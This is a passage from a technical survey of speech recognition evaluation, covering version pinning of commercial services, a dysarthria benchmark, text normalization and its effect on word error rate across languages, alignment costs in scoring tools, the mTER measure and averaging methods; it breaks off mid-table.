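Frequent checks of a paid service can become expensive, so Chen and colleagues developed a method, MASA, that needs fewer calls. It divides the recordings into groups by correct answer and difficulty, and sends more recordings from groups where the service's answers vary. If group *g* makes up a share *p*(*g*) of the data, its ideal number of calls is proportional to *p*(*g*) × σ(*g*), where

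σ(*g*)² = 1 − Σⱼ *q*ⱼ²

and *q*ⱼ is the share of recordings in the group for which the service answers *j*. If the service always answers "one" for a group, σ² is 1 − 1² = 0, and more calls would add nothing. If it answers "four" half the time and "five" half the time, σ² is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. MASA estimates these values as the answers arrive. It achieved the same precision as random sampling with up to 90% fewer calls. The formula assumes a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't work directly for full transcripts, but the idea of checking difficult recordings more often should still apply.

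### Version names, snapshots and shutdowns

A tester can guard against some changes by requesting a specific version. OpenAI's *GPT-4o Transcribe* describes snapshots, which lock in one version of a model to keep its behavior consistent. But this model's default snapshot has the same undated name as the model itself, so readers of a paper can't tell from the name when the version dates from. The documentation of msgflux, a software library for calling such services, lists a clearer, dated name for the smaller model: gpt-4o-mini-transcribe-2025-12-15.

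Other providers put a version number in the model's name. Google released Chirp 3 for general use on 13 October 2025 under a new identifier, chirp_3, which customers have to request by name. Deepgram's nova-3 and AssemblyAI's universal-3-6-pro also identify the model's generation. Reporting a version number is much better than reporting only the company's name, but the number alone doesn't guarantee that the provider will never update the model under it.

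An AssemblyAI result for Urdu would be meaningless without the model's version number. The March 2026 leaderboard tested Universal 3 Pro, and later that year the dictation study tested versions 3.5 and 3.6. The two later versions were almost equal on quiet English, with WERs of 9.0% and 8.2%. On Urdu, version 3.5 had a WER of 91.5% and version 3.6 had 15.1%, mainly because version 3.5 has no Urdu option and transcribed most of the clips in the script used for Hindi.

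Some services have no informative model name to report. Chu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial services for *FA-Bench*, a benchmark of how accurately systems time each word, and published the version and settings of each. Their list names Deepgram Nova-3, ElevenLabs Scribe v2 and Google Chirp 2, but for Microsoft Azure and Amazon Transcribe it gives only "en-US", the code for American English. If Amazon replaces its model, that label will stay the same. Amazon had the lowest WER of the speech recognition services on conversational recordings, 10.3% on clean audio and 12.3% on audio with added noise or echo. Chu and colleagues plan to publish new results periodically, which would at least show when scores change.

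Pinning a version works only as long as the provider keeps it running. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down whisper-1 and its GPT-4o transcription models on 26 February 2027. After that, nobody will be able to rerun a test of whisper-1. Testers will still be able to download the open Whisper checkpoints, but they won't know which one matches the service or what processing OpenAI added. According to OpenAI's migration guide, file requests to the replacement go to the same address as before, so testers who record only the address won't know which model they tested.

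A replacement may also be worse for some speakers even if its average is better. *Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on many English accents. WER on mainstream American English was often close to zero, but on minority accents it sometimes rose by as much as 65 points from one generation of systems to the next. The systems came from different organizations and most were open, so the study did not measure one provider's updates, but its results suggest that customers should test a replacement on their own speakers before switching.

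### A dated test of eight services

Alsayegh and Masood's study of dysarthria, a speech disorder, is a good model for testing services that may change. They sent 732 recordings of eight speakers to eight services on 17 and 18 September 2025. The short window made it unlikely that a provider would replace its model during the test. They gave every service the same audio, without noise reduction, and used each provider's default decoding settings. They scored all transcripts with the same normalizer and released their code and configuration files.

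The recordings come from TORGO, a public collection that grades each speaker's dysarthria as mild, moderate or severe. Alsayegh and Masood report these WERs:

| Service | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| OpenAI whisper-1 | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1% | 23.8% | 63.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8% | 21.8% | 64.0% |
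| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Mini | 1.4% | 25.5% | 66.0% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 31.6% | 68.8% |

Each figure is an average over utterances, with each utterance capped at 100%. Without the cap, one Gemini 2.5 Flash output of about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence would have dominated that model's average. Only four speakers have severe dysarthria, and their results vary widely, with an average WER across services of 49.3% for one and 77.5% for another. The one-point gap between AssemblyAI and whisper-1 is therefore weak evidence that either is better for a new speaker. The evidence that errors rise steeply from mild to severe dysarthria is much stronger, because the rise appears in all eight services.

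The study also tested how much default settings matter. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and the two Gemini models are general language models that accept audio, and customers can give them written instructions. Without instructions, GPT-4o answered in a language other than English for 38 of the 284 severe recordings, and GPT-4o Mini did so for 54. Asking for a verbatim English transcript reduced these counts to 11 or fewer. With the longest of three instructions, GPT-4o's WER on severe dysarthria fell from 60.1% to 52.9%, level with whisper-1. The same instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER on moderate dysarthria from 22.5% to 27.1%. A ranking at default settings is fair for customers who use the defaults, but it can reverse for those who write a short instruction.

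Alsayegh and Masood call their results a "time-stamped benchmark". They warn that providers revise their services without guaranteeing versions, and advise readers to check current performance before choosing a service. Their claim that any later difference must come from a change by the provider, because they fixed the settings, is too strong. They sent each recording only once per condition and left the temperature at the default, so some outputs might vary between identical calls. Repeating a small part of the test on the same two days would have shown how much variation there was. They also describe AssemblyAI as the "default model", without a version, which makes it harder for a later tester to know what to compare.

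### Why services have no RTFx

The Open ASR Leaderboard leaves RTFx blank for commercial services. A tester can time only the whole interval between sending a recording and receiving the text, not the provider's computing alone. Upload times and other factors can distort that measurement, according to The Decoder's *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models*.

Suppose a service needs 0.1 seconds to transcribe a 10-second clip, but the upload, the wait for a free machine and the reply take another 0.9 seconds. The tester would calculate an RTFx of 10, although the model runs at 100. If the tester sends 20 clips at once and the provider processes them on 20 machines, all the text still arrives after about a second and the apparent RTFx is 200. None of these numbers can be compared fairly with an open model on a single A100. Picovoice, which sells speech recognition software,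 likewise leaves computing cost and model size for cloud services out of its own benchmark because the data is not available.

Waiting time is still worth reporting as a property of the service. Alsayegh and Masood measured all their services from the same network location, and the typical wait for a short sentence ranged from 1.6 seconds for GPT-4o Mini to 13.1 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's average was 3.4 seconds for one speaker and 36.1 seconds for another, although their sentences were similar in length. Waiting time also depends on how the service is called. Deepgram's Nova-3 took about 2.7 seconds to return a sentence in that study, but in the dictation study it returned the final text less than 0.4 seconds after the speaker stopped. The dictation test was live, so the service had received most of the audio before the clock started.

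### Testing a service as a whole

Providers can reasonably argue that hidden steps are part of the product. A customer can't buy AssemblyAI's recognition model without its speech detector, so a test of the model alone would describe something nobody can use. Automatic updates can also give customers a better model without any work on their part. Google Cloud advises anyone who relies on speech recognition for critical systems to measure how it performs within their larger system. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, follows similar reasoning. It calls the providers' services directly "to reflect end-user performance" and tests each combination of model and provider separately.

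This is a good reason to test the whole service, as long as the result is labeled correctly. In the dictation study, Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of 100 clips with several people talking in the background. On the other 33, its WER was 40.3%. If the clips are about equally long and a missing transcript counts as 100%, the overall WER is roughly 80%. A customer needs the higher figure, because a missing transcript is useless whatever the reason. A researcher comparing recognition models would learn more from the lower one, though the clips Gemini transcribed may have been easier.

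Commercial providers don't disclose their models' designs, so a service's score can't support claims about why its model works. Srivastav and colleagues can therefore rely only on open models when they conclude that a certain combination of encoder and decoder gives the lowest WER.

A useful label for the AssemblyAI result above would be "AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro, live streaming, English selected, otherwise default settings, October to November 2026". The tester should also publish the full list of settings and the number of failed requests, and save every transcript. *CEASR* (Ulasik, Hürlimann and colleagues, 2020) provides a collection of transcripts from commercial and open systems that other researchers can study without running the systems again. The dictation study has also released its transcripts, so researchers can still rescore them after the providers retire these models.

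## Text normalization before scoring

Anyone who scores a transcript first has to decide which differences from the reference count as errors. Without text normalization, a correct transcript can have a very high WER.

Suppose the reference is "uh we're gonna pay twelve point seven million dollars" and a system writes "We're going to pay $12.7 million." Only "pay" is identical in both texts, so the scoring program counts five substitutions and three deletions, or 8 errors in 9 words. The table adds one normalization step at a time and keeps the earlier ones:

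| Step added | What changes | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| Convert to lowercase | "We're" becomes "we're" | 8 of 9 | 89% |
| Remove the final period | "million." becomes "million" | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Remove fillers | "uh" disappears from the reference | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Write numbers as words | "$12.7 million" becomes "twelve point seven million dollars" | 2 of 8 | 25% |
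| Accept equivalent forms | "gonna" counts as equal to "going to" | 0 of 8 | 0% |

Lowercasing makes "we're" match but doesn't reduce the error count. The program still needs three edits before "pay", because it has to delete "uh" and turn "gonna" into two words. Writing out the amount helps most, removing four errors.

### What each step does

Case is the easiest difference to remove. The program can convert both texts to capitals, as SpeechColab's pipeline does, or both to lowercase, as Whisper's does.

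Punctuation is harder to remove because some marks have other uses. Du and colleagues mention the apostrophe in contractions, the period and comma in numbers, and the hyphen in compounds. If a program deletes every symbol first, "$12.7 million" becomes "127 million" and a correctly transcribed amount counts as an error, so number rules have to run before the program removes punctuation.

To remove fillers, a program deletes every word on a list, so "uh yeah um that's good" becomes "yeah that's good". This method can't catch repetitions and false starts, and Du and colleagues say they have no reliable way to detect these. It can also delete words that mean something. Whisper's list has six entries, including "mhm", which can be a speaker's whole answer to a yes-or-no question.

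Most normalizers for English convert British spellings to American ones, such as "theatre" to "theater" and "apologise" to "apologize". According to Hugging Face, the Open ASR Leaderboard does too.

Numbers have the most written forms. SpeechColab's pipeline turns "8.30 a.m." into "eight thirty AM", "the 1980s" into "the nineteen eighties", "12.7kg" into "twelve point seven kilograms" and "1/3" into "one third". The rules depend on context, because "1980" is "nineteen eighty" as a year but not as a quantity. Converting words to digits is easier because it doesn't require guessing how the speaker said the number. Srivastav and colleagues explain that the Open ASR Leaderboard works in this direction and turns "zero" into "0".

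The last group consists of contractions, abbreviations and compounds, such as "we're" and "we are", "OK" and "okay", or "storyteller", "story-teller" and "story teller". If the reference has "storyteller" and the output has "story teller", the program counts two errors for one correct word, a substitution and an insertion.

### Switching off one step at a time

Du and colleagues measured the importance of these steps with their 19 systems and the GigaSpeech test set. They first scored all the transcripts with the full pipeline. Then they switched off one component, scored the same transcripts again, switched it back on and went to the next. They never switched off case conversion. These are the WERs and ranks of the 11 best systems:

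| System | Full pipeline | Punctuation kept | Numbers not rewritten | No equivalent forms | Fillers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 9.02% (1) | 9.81% (1) | 9.02% (1) | 10.46% (1) | 9.68% (1) |
| Whisper large-v2 | 9.19% (2) | 22.43% (14) | 10.88% (4) | 10.57% (2) | 9.91% (3) |
| Google USM | 9.23% (3) | 9.85% (2) | 10.77% (3) | 10.75% (3) | 9.85% (2) |
| Whisper large-v1 | 9.68% (4) | 22.62% (15) | 11.34% (5) | 11.12% (5) | 10.39% (5) |
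| k2 GigaSpeech | 9.71% (5) | 10.34% (3) | 9.72% (2) | 11.06% (4) | 10.36% (4) |
| Tencent | 10.37% (6) | 20.88% (13) | 11.42% (6) | 11.70% (6) | 10.94% (6) |
| NVIDIA Conformer Transducer XL | 11.53% (7) | 12.35% (4) | 11.53% (7) | 12.78% (7) | 12.22% (7) |
| Amazon | 11.71% (8) | 23.78% (16) | 13.30% (11) | 13.05% (8) | 12.30% (8) |
| Google, older service | 11.78% (9) | 12.41% (5) | 13.29% (10) | 13.32% (10) | 12.48% (9) |
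| NVIDIA Conformer CTC large | 12.01% (10) | 12.81% (6) | 12.01% (8) | 13.27% (9) | 12.62% (10) |
| Alibaba | 12.83% (11) | 13.71% (7) | 12.83% (9) | 13.98% (11) | 13.44% (11) |

Punctuation has by far the largest effect, but only on four systems. Leaving it in raised WER by 10.5 to 13.2 points for the two Whisper models, Tencent and Amazon, and by less than 0.9 points for the other 15 systems. For Whisper large-v2, about one word in eight was counted as wrong only because of punctuation. With punctuation left in, the open model data2vec ranked four places above Whisper large-v2, although it makes nearly twice as many errors under the full pipeline.

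Systems that write no punctuation lost very little, so the reference text in this test must have had little punctuation. If the reference had been fully punctuated, the penalty would have fallen on these systems instead.

Without number rewriting, Whisper, Amazon and both Google services scored 1.5 to 1.7 points worse, and Tencent scored 1.1 points worse. The other systems' scores hardly changed, because they already write numbers as words. Microsoft's service did this only because Du and colleagues had turned off its number formatting. Whisper large-v2 was 0.52 points ahead of the k2 model under the full pipeline, but 1.16 points behind without number rewriting.

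Equivalent forms changed every system's score by 0.4 to 1.5 points. The change was similar for most systems, so only two pairs of adjacent systems swapped places in the ranking. A normalization step can therefore change scores a lot without changing the ranking much.

Fillers had a smaller effect, changing WER by 0.6 to 0.7 points for the 13 best systems. Du and colleagues describe this as a relative increase of about 10%, but their table shows at most 8%. Four models trained or fine-tuned on LibriSpeech changed by only 0.04 to 0.21 points. One possible reason is that their training data didn't contain "uh", so they output a short word such as "a" instead. That word counts as a substitution if the reference keeps its fillers and as an insertion if it doesn't, so the number of errors stays the same. The spelling step changed WER by less than 0.1 points and never changed the ranking of the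 systems.

Du and colleagues ran the systems in October 2022 and March 2023, so their ranking is out of date. Normalization still affects how systems compare, because current systems also differ in whether they write punctuation and digits.

### Newer tests

CASABLANCA's *Why Your ASR Benchmark Isn't Telling You the Whole Truth*, a company blog post from 2026, describes a similar test with Whisper large-v3 on 1,000 German recordings. Removing punctuation lowered WER by up to five points, while changing the quantization level or decoding strategy had little effect. The post also cites Artificial Analysis results for large-v3, in which WER ranges from 4.1% to 10.1% depending on which company hosts the model. Normalization can't explain that gap, because all those transcripts went through the same scoring rules.

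*The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) tests the effect of number formatting on WER using VoxPopuli, which has two reference transcripts for each recording, one with numbers mostly in digits and one with numbers in words. After case and punctuation are removed, the WER between the two English transcripts is 0.98%, so a perfect transcript that matched one reference would have a WER of about 1% against the other. Normalizing the numbers in both transcripts reduces the difference to 0.31%, which is mostly because of compounds such as "well being" and "wellbeing".

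Kacprzak and Fraś also ran Whisper large-v3 in two ways. Normally it writes digits. With a short prompt containing phrases such as "seventy-five percent", it tends to write numbers as words. These are its WERs against the reference with numbers in words:

| Test set and scoring | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper large-v3 with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| English, numbers not normalized | 8.46% | 8.38% |
| English, numbers normalized in both texts | 7.87% | 8.36% |
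| Polish, numbers not normalized | 7.85% | 7.52% |
| Polish, numbers normalized in both texts | 6.97% | 7.23% |

After number normalization, the prompted version of the model is worse by 0.49 points in English and 0.26 in Polish, although the prompt seems to improve the model in both languages when numbers are not normalized. A developer who relied on the unnormalized scores would have adopted a prompt that makes recognition slightly worse but matches the style of the reference.

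The test also shows why a scoring program has to apply the same rules to the reference and the system's output. NVIDIA's Canary 1B, which writes all numbers as words, had an English WER of 5.95% against the reference with numbers written as words. Normalizing only the output raised the WER to 6.73%, and normalizing only the reference raised it to 6.46%. Normalizing both lowered it to 5.64%.

### One common form or several accepted forms

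A normalizer can either rewrite equivalent forms into one chosen form before scoring, or leave them in place and let the scoring program accept any of them.

Whisper's English normalizer removes bracketed text and the six fillers, expands contractions, converts numbers to digits and British spellings to American ones, and deletes most other symbols. It would turn both versions of the example sentence into "we are going to pay $12700000".

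Rewriting variants to a common form before scoring is simple and works with any scoring program, and anyone can read the rewritten texts to see what changed. However, someone has to choose the common form, and some variants have no single correct expansion. "He's" can mean "he is" or "he has", so a rule that always writes "he is" turns a correct "he's" into an error when the reference has "he has".

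NIST's older system also mostly rewrites text, using lists of rules known as GLM files. NIST's *GMLRules.txt* (1996) explains that each rule replaces one string with another, sometimes only next to certain words. For example, one rule changes "Falkner" to "Faulkner" only after "William". The program moves through the text from left to right, applies the first rule that fits at each position, and then continues after the replaced string.

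A rule can also list alternatives. *en20040920.glm*, a file made for a 2004 NIST evaluation and later expanded, changes "gonna" to "going to" but accepts either "are not" or "have not" for "ain't". It also replaces "uh-huh" and "mm-hmm" with one symbol for agreement and "uh-uh" with another for disagreement, so confusing yes and no counts as an error. Whisper's normalizer instead deletes "mhm".

The same file shows how easily long rule lists go wrong. One rule changes "enquiry" to "inquery", apparently a typing error, and a rule from a later project changes "inquiry" to "enquiry". Because the program goes through the text only once, the two spellings still don't match afterward. Splitting compounds also makes them count for more in the score. The file turns "nonetheless" into "none the less", so missing that one word counts as three errors.

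Du and colleagues' dynamic alternative expansion accepts variants during the comparison. The program replaces each listed word or phrase in the output with a set of options and leaves the reference as the transcriber wrote it. For example, "We're here early" becomes "(We're | We are) here early", and the program picks the option that best matches the reference. It has to match an option as a whole, so a system gets no credit for matching only part of one.

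Leaving the reference unchanged keeps its word count constant, so an evaluator can add equivalents later without changing the denominator of old scores. The evaluator also doesn't have to decide whether "gonna" or "going to" is the proper form. However, the scoring program has to support these equivalents, and saved text files don't show which variants it accepted. SpeechColab uses this method only for contractions, abbreviations and compounds, and rewrites numbers, spelling and fillers before scoring.

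The choice can change a score even if both methods work perfectly. Suppose the system in the example makes one real mistake and writes "play" instead of "pay". SpeechColab's pipeline counts one error in the 8 remaining words of the reference, a WER of 12.5%. Whisper's pipeline turns the whole amount into one word, which shortens the reference to 6 words, so the same error gives a WER of 16.7%. If the system instead gets two digits of the amount wrong, the WER is 25% with SpeechColab's pipeline and 16.7% with Whisper's. Kacprzak and Fraś also point out that writing numbers as digits shortens the reference and gives all other errors more weight.

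### Faults and changes in the rules

Whisper's normalizer has become the usual starting point for English. The Open ASR Leaderboard follows it closely, and Artificial Analysis adds its own rules on top of it. Kacprzak and Fraś give several examples of correct transcripts that it scores as wrong:

| Reference | Output | What the normalizer does | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's twelve twenty-five. | It's 12:25. | Writes the time as "1225" in the reference but as "12 25" in the output | 67% |
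| Width is 0.01 mm. | Width is one hundredth millimeter. | Deletes "mm" because it is on the list of fillers, and writes the fraction as "100th" | 133% |
| One hundred, two, one, one. | 100, 2, 1, 1. | Removes the commas too early and joins the four numbers in the reference into "10211" | 400% |

Such cases are rare in parliamentary speeches but common in measurements, phone numbers and codes, so they could harm a test of call-center recordings much more than they harmed these researchers' data.

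The bracket rule, which is meant to remove notes such as "[laughter]", would also delete the area code from a phone number transcribed as "(303) 775-4498".

Artificial Analysis has been fixing such problems gradually. Its rules treat "(303) 775-4498" and "303 775 4498" as equal, keep bracketed words that someone said, and remove only labels such as "[music]". Version 2.1, from April 2026, added handling for number ranges and identification codes, and stopped "twelve million twelve million" from becoming 24,000,000. Version 2.2, from May, made "mg/dL" equal to "milligrams per deciliter" and "gmail.com" equal to "gmail dot com". The rules also keep symbols that carry meaning, so dropping the dollar sign from "$50" still counts as an error.

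Each of these changes makes the scores more accurate but less comparable with the previous month's. Systems that write more digits, codes and symbols benefit most from each new rule that treats two written forms as equivalent.

A normalizer can also favor the model it was developed with. Whisper's developers recognized this risk and compared their normalizer with one from an independent research project. The two had similar effects on most test sets, but on read newspaper text and two sets of telephone calls, OpenAI's normalizer lowered Whisper's WER significantly more than that of other models. The newspaper text contains many amounts of money and the calls contain many contractions, which the other normalizer treated less leniently. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's rules are unfair, because "you're" and "you are" are equivalent, but a developer's own normalizer is a poor choice as the only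 one in a comparison with competitors.

### Languages other than English

For other languages, Whisper's developers wrote only a basic normalizer because they lacked the linguistic knowledge to do more. It lowercases the text, removes anything in brackets, and replaces punctuation, symbols and combining marks with spaces. It has no rules for numbers, fillers, spelling or contractions. It separates every character in Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao and Burmese, which don't put spaces between words, so the resulting "WER" is a character error rate.

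Removing combining marks badly damages text in Indian scripts, because most vowels that follow a consonant in these scripts count as marks in Unicode, the standard for encoding text. *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) shows that the Hindi word for "example", उदाहरण, becomes उद हरण because the normalizer replaces the long vowel in the middle with a space. In Malayalam, a two-word sentence becomes five fragments. Finnish doesn't have this problem because the normalizer first combines "a" and its two dots into the single letter "ä".

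The damage lowers WER for two reasons. Words that differ only in their vowel signs can become identical, which hides real errors. Long words also break into several pieces, so a mistake in one part of a word may count as one error in three words instead of one error in one.

Manohar and colleagues tested Whisper-small and versions of it that others had fine-tuned for each language, using FLEURS, a multilingual set of read sentences. The table shows by how many percentage points normalization lowered WER:

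| Language | Original Whisper-small | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

For the original model, WER fell from 86.9% to 65.0% in Hindi, from 93.3% to 51.8% in Tamil and from 287.4% to 135.2% in Malayalam. Some of each drop is legitimate because the normalizer also removes punctuation, but the English and Finnish results suggest that punctuation accounts for only a few points. The results for the fine-tuned models are more worrying because those models are good enough to use, and a drop of 34 points could make a mediocre Malayalam system look excellent.

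Manohar and colleagues report that Meta also used OpenAI's routine to evaluate its MMS and Seamless models, that AssemblyAI used it for Conformer-1, and that Hugging Face included it in Transformers. In *Whisper's evaluated metrics are kind of wrong for a bunch of languages*, the blogger thennal10 also blames the basic normalizer for misleading published scores. An Indian-language WER computed with this routine cannot be meaningfully compared with one from a team that kept the vowel signs.

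Newer projects write rules for each language. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) uses a normalizer for Hindi, Telugu and Odia that keeps the vowels and removes only harmless differences. It unifies two ways of encoding the same letter and writes digits as words in the Indian number system, which counts in lakhs (100,000) and crores (10 million). No native speaker has yet checked the number words for Telugu and Odia, so the researchers warn against comparing their WERs in these languages with those from other studies.

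*AfriSwitch* (2026), a benchmark of African speech in which people change languages within a conversation, needs rules for two spelling systems at once. It normalizes fillers and numbers and adds rules for individual languages, because a general normalizer either ignores or breaks local spelling conventions. It does not use a language model to correct the transcripts before scoring, because such a model handles some languages better than others and the scores would partly reflect those differences.

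Numbers can cause problems even in languages with the Latin alphabet. After basic normalization, the year 1984 spelled out is one word in German, three in English, four in Polish, five in Spanish and six in French. A system that outputs "1984" when the reference spells out the year therefore makes one error in German and six in French.

Polish is difficult to normalize because number words have many grammatical endings. Kacprzak and Fraś wrote a normalizer that converts the various forms to digits and handles dates, times and decimal commas before it removes punctuation. They tested it on 128 recordings from the Polish parliament, where speakers often mention laws, dates and sums of money. The digit and word versions of the transcripts differed by about 2.2% before normalization and not at all afterward. That result somewhat overstates how well the normalizer works, since they used these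 recordings to check it and wrote the digit version themselves. On Polish VoxPopuli, the difference fell from 1.28% to 0.30%.

In the parliamentary recordings, normalizing numbers in both the reference and the transcript lowered Whisper large-v3's WER from 15.34% to 13.32% and that of NVIDIA's Canary 1B v2 from 17.49% to 15.45% when the reference wrote numbers as words. These drops of about 2 points are much larger than many gaps in multilingual rankings. On the Open ASR Leaderboard's multilingual track in March 2026, Canary 1B v2 had an average WER of 4.60% and Whisper large-v3 had 4.81%. According to Kacprzak and Fraś, that leaderboard uses Whisper's normalization, which does not change numbers outside English, and Canary 1B v2 mostly writes numbers as words while Whisper mostly writes digits. Number style could account for the whole 0.21-point gap or be hiding a larger one, depending on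 how the references write numbers.

Some systems write an Indian language in Latin letters although the reference uses the native script. Pattnayak (2026), in *SN-WER*, proposes converting both texts to the same script before scoring:

SN-WER(*R*, *H*) = WER(*T*(*R*), *T*(*H*))

On FLEURS, converting the output to the script of the reference before scoring lowered the average WER over five languages from 70% to 64% for Whisper large-v3 and from 32% to 30% for MMS. The order of the models stayed the same. Different conversion tools gave nearly identical results, and conversion made fewer than 0.1% of words indistinguishable from another word.

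Pattnayak overstates how much of the script problem the method solves. In one test, he converted half of the output words to Latin letters, which raised WER by 23.4 points and SN-WER by 15.8. He calls this a 67% reduction, but 15.8 is 67% of 23.4, so the method removed only about a third of the artificial increase. In a second test, he replaced words with wrong ones, and SN-WER rose slightly more than WER. The method is therefore unlikely to hide real recognition errors, but a high SN-WER may still include many script differences.

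### Errors that normalization hides

The usual objection to heavy normalization is that readers do care about formatting. Captions without punctuation are tiring to read, and "us" instead of "US" can change the meaning of a sentence. Suppose the reference shows the text that a customer wants: "We're going to pay $12.7 million." One system writes exactly this, and another writes "we're going to pay twelve point seven million dollars":

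| System's output | WER, formatted text | WER, normalized text |
|---|---|---|
| We're going to pay $12.7 million. | 0% | 0% |
| we're going to pay twelve point seven million dollars | 100% | 0% |

The normalized score correctly shows that both systems recognized every word. Someone who has to publish the transcript would still much prefer the first system, but a leaderboard that reports only normalized scores can't show why and gives developers no reason to improve formatting.

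The formatted score is just as misleading on its own. It makes the second system look as if it recognized nothing correctly, and it counts a missing comma as heavily as a wrong name. It also depends entirely on the style of the reference. Against the verbatim reference at the start of this section, the well-formatted output had a WER of 89%.

Reporting both normalized and unnormalized scores solves most of this problem. The normalized score measures word recognition, and the difference between the two shows how far a system's formatting is from the reference. An evaluator can also switch off normalization steps individually, as Du and colleagues did, to find out whether the difference comes from punctuation, numbers or something else.

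Pattnayak recommends the same for scripts. SN-WER can be more useful for search or indexing, where users may not see the transcript. Captions and teaching materials need to be in the right script, so he advises reporting ordinary WER as well for these uses.

Users also disagree about which format is right, since a lawyer may want every "um" transcribed while a journalist may want none. One recent approach tells the system in plain language which style to use, then skips the normalization step that would erase the difference. In a test of four models, the ranking changed depending on whether the instruction concerned number formatting, names, disfluencies or case.

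A formatted score also needs a reference in the desired format, and many test sets don't have one. LibriSpeech's transcripts have no punctuation or case distinctions, so a system can only lose points there for formatting its text well. VoxPopuli has two versions of each transcript, which makes both kinds of score possible, though the formatted version has a few missing words and other mistakes.

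## Word alignment, averaging and statistical uncertainty

After normalization, a scoring program counts the errors between the two cleaned texts for each recording and combines the counts into one score. Programs can differ in both steps. The score also has a margin of error, which few leaderboards publish.

### How scoring programs count errors

To count errors, the program lines up the two texts using matches, substitutions, insertions and deletions. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) explains that the alignment has to move forward through both texts, so it can't match a phrase that comes too early in the output without skipping other words. Each edit has a penalty, and the program looks for the alignment with the lowest total.

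The costs differ between programs. SpeechColab's program charges 1 for every edit. According to NIST's documentation, sclite charges 3 for an insertion or deletion and 4 for a substitution. Robertson (2020), in *WSJ scoring + NIST compatibility*, asked on the Kaldi mailing list whether that toolkit's scoring program, which also seems to use equal costs, gives different WERs from sclite. It can. If the reference is "we should leave right now" and the output is "right now they all left", there are two plausible alignments:

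| Alignment | Edits | Errors | Total with equal costs | Total in sclite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair the words one by one | 5 substitutions | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Match "right now" | 3 deletions, 3 insertions | 6 | 6 | 18 |

A program that weights all error types equally chooses the top row and reports a WER of 100%. sclite chooses the bottom row, which is a more sensible alignment but gives a higher WER of 120%. Equal weights always give the smallest possible number of errors, so sclite can report more errors on the same words but never fewer. The two counts differ only where several errors fall close together, which should be rare in an accurate transcript.

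The WER can also depend on which of two tied alignments the program happens to keep. With "leave it now" as the reference and "now they left" as the output, sclite's total cost is 12 whether it counts three substitutions or matches "now" and counts two deletions and two insertions. With equal costs, a tie can't change the WER, but it can turn two substitutions into a deletion and an insertion. Claims about how many words a system inserts are therefore less exact than its total error rate.

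A Kaldi maintainer replied to Robertson that sclite tends to be more lenient with some options. One option in NIST's list accepts an unfinished word in the reference, such as "trans-", if the output word begins with the same letters. Others delete hyphens or split words into characters, which changes what the program counts as a word. Another aligns the texts with a general file-comparison tool, which takes about half the time but gives higher error rates.

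sclite scores only the recordings listed in the output file. If a service returns no text for a recording and the tester leaves out that line, the missing words don't count as deletions. In the dictation study, leaving out those lines would have given Gemini a WER of about 40% on noisy clips instead of roughly 80%.

The WER formula divides by zero when the reference is empty. In this case, 8x8's *jiwer 4.0.0*, a Python package for computing WER, returns 0 if the output is also empty and otherwise returns the number of inserted words. If a system writes "peaceful silence" for a silent clip, jiwer therefore gives a WER of 200% on that clip. Removing silent clips from the test avoids such scores, but the test then no longer measures the text a system invents for those clips.

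### SpeechColab's modified error rate

Du and colleagues object that WER treats the reference and the output unequally. In their example from earlier, the output had ten more words than the 13-word reference, which gave a WER of 76.9%. If the two texts were swapped, the same ten words would be deletions from a 23-word reference, and the WER would be 10 / 23 = 43.5%.

Their modified token error rate (mTER) divides by the length of the longer text:

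mTER = *d*(*r*, *h*) / max(|*r*|, |*h*|)

Here *d* is the number of edits, and |*r*| and |*h*| are the numbers of words in the reference and the output. The example now gives 43.5% in both directions. Du and colleagues took the idea from a theoretical measure of similarity, the length of the shortest computer program that turns one text into the other. They count word edits instead because nobody can compute that length in general.

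They tested the new measure with their 19 systems on 11 datasets. About 66% of the 209 scores stayed the same, and the others fell by less than 4% in relative terms. For single utterances transcribed by Whisper large-v1, 13% of the scores changed, and those above 100% fell to 100% or less. The dataset scores probably changed little because words a system invents in one utterance can be offset by words it leaves out in another.

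Du and colleagues call mTER backward-compatible, meaning that people can still compare it with older WERs. That holds for most scores but not for every ranking. On accented VoxPopuli speech, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 21.00%, behind Whisper large-v1 and NVIDIA's largest NeMo model, both at 20.80%. Under mTER, wav2vec 2.0 moved ahead with 20.19%, while the other two stayed at 20.80%. mTER penalizes insertions less for systems that output too many words, which is a questionable advantage now that invented text is a common problem.

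The claim that mTER meets all the mathematical requirements for a distance is also wrong. The distance between two texts must never exceed the sum of their distances to a third text. The mTER between "yes no" and "no yes" is 2/2, or 1, but their distances to "yes no yes" add up to only 1/3 + 1/3, or 2/3. This flaw doesn't affect leaderboards, which compare each output only with its own reference.

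### Three ways to average

An evaluator can add up all errors and divide by all reference words (pooling), average the WERs of the individual recordings, or average the WERs of whole test sets (the macro-average). In this invented example, systems A and B transcribe one recording from a first test set and two from a second:

| Recording | Words | Errors, A | Errors, B | WER, A | WER, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
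| Set 1, lecture | 900 | 45 | 63 | 5% | 7% |
| Set 2, phone call | 80 | 16 | 8 | 20% | 10% |
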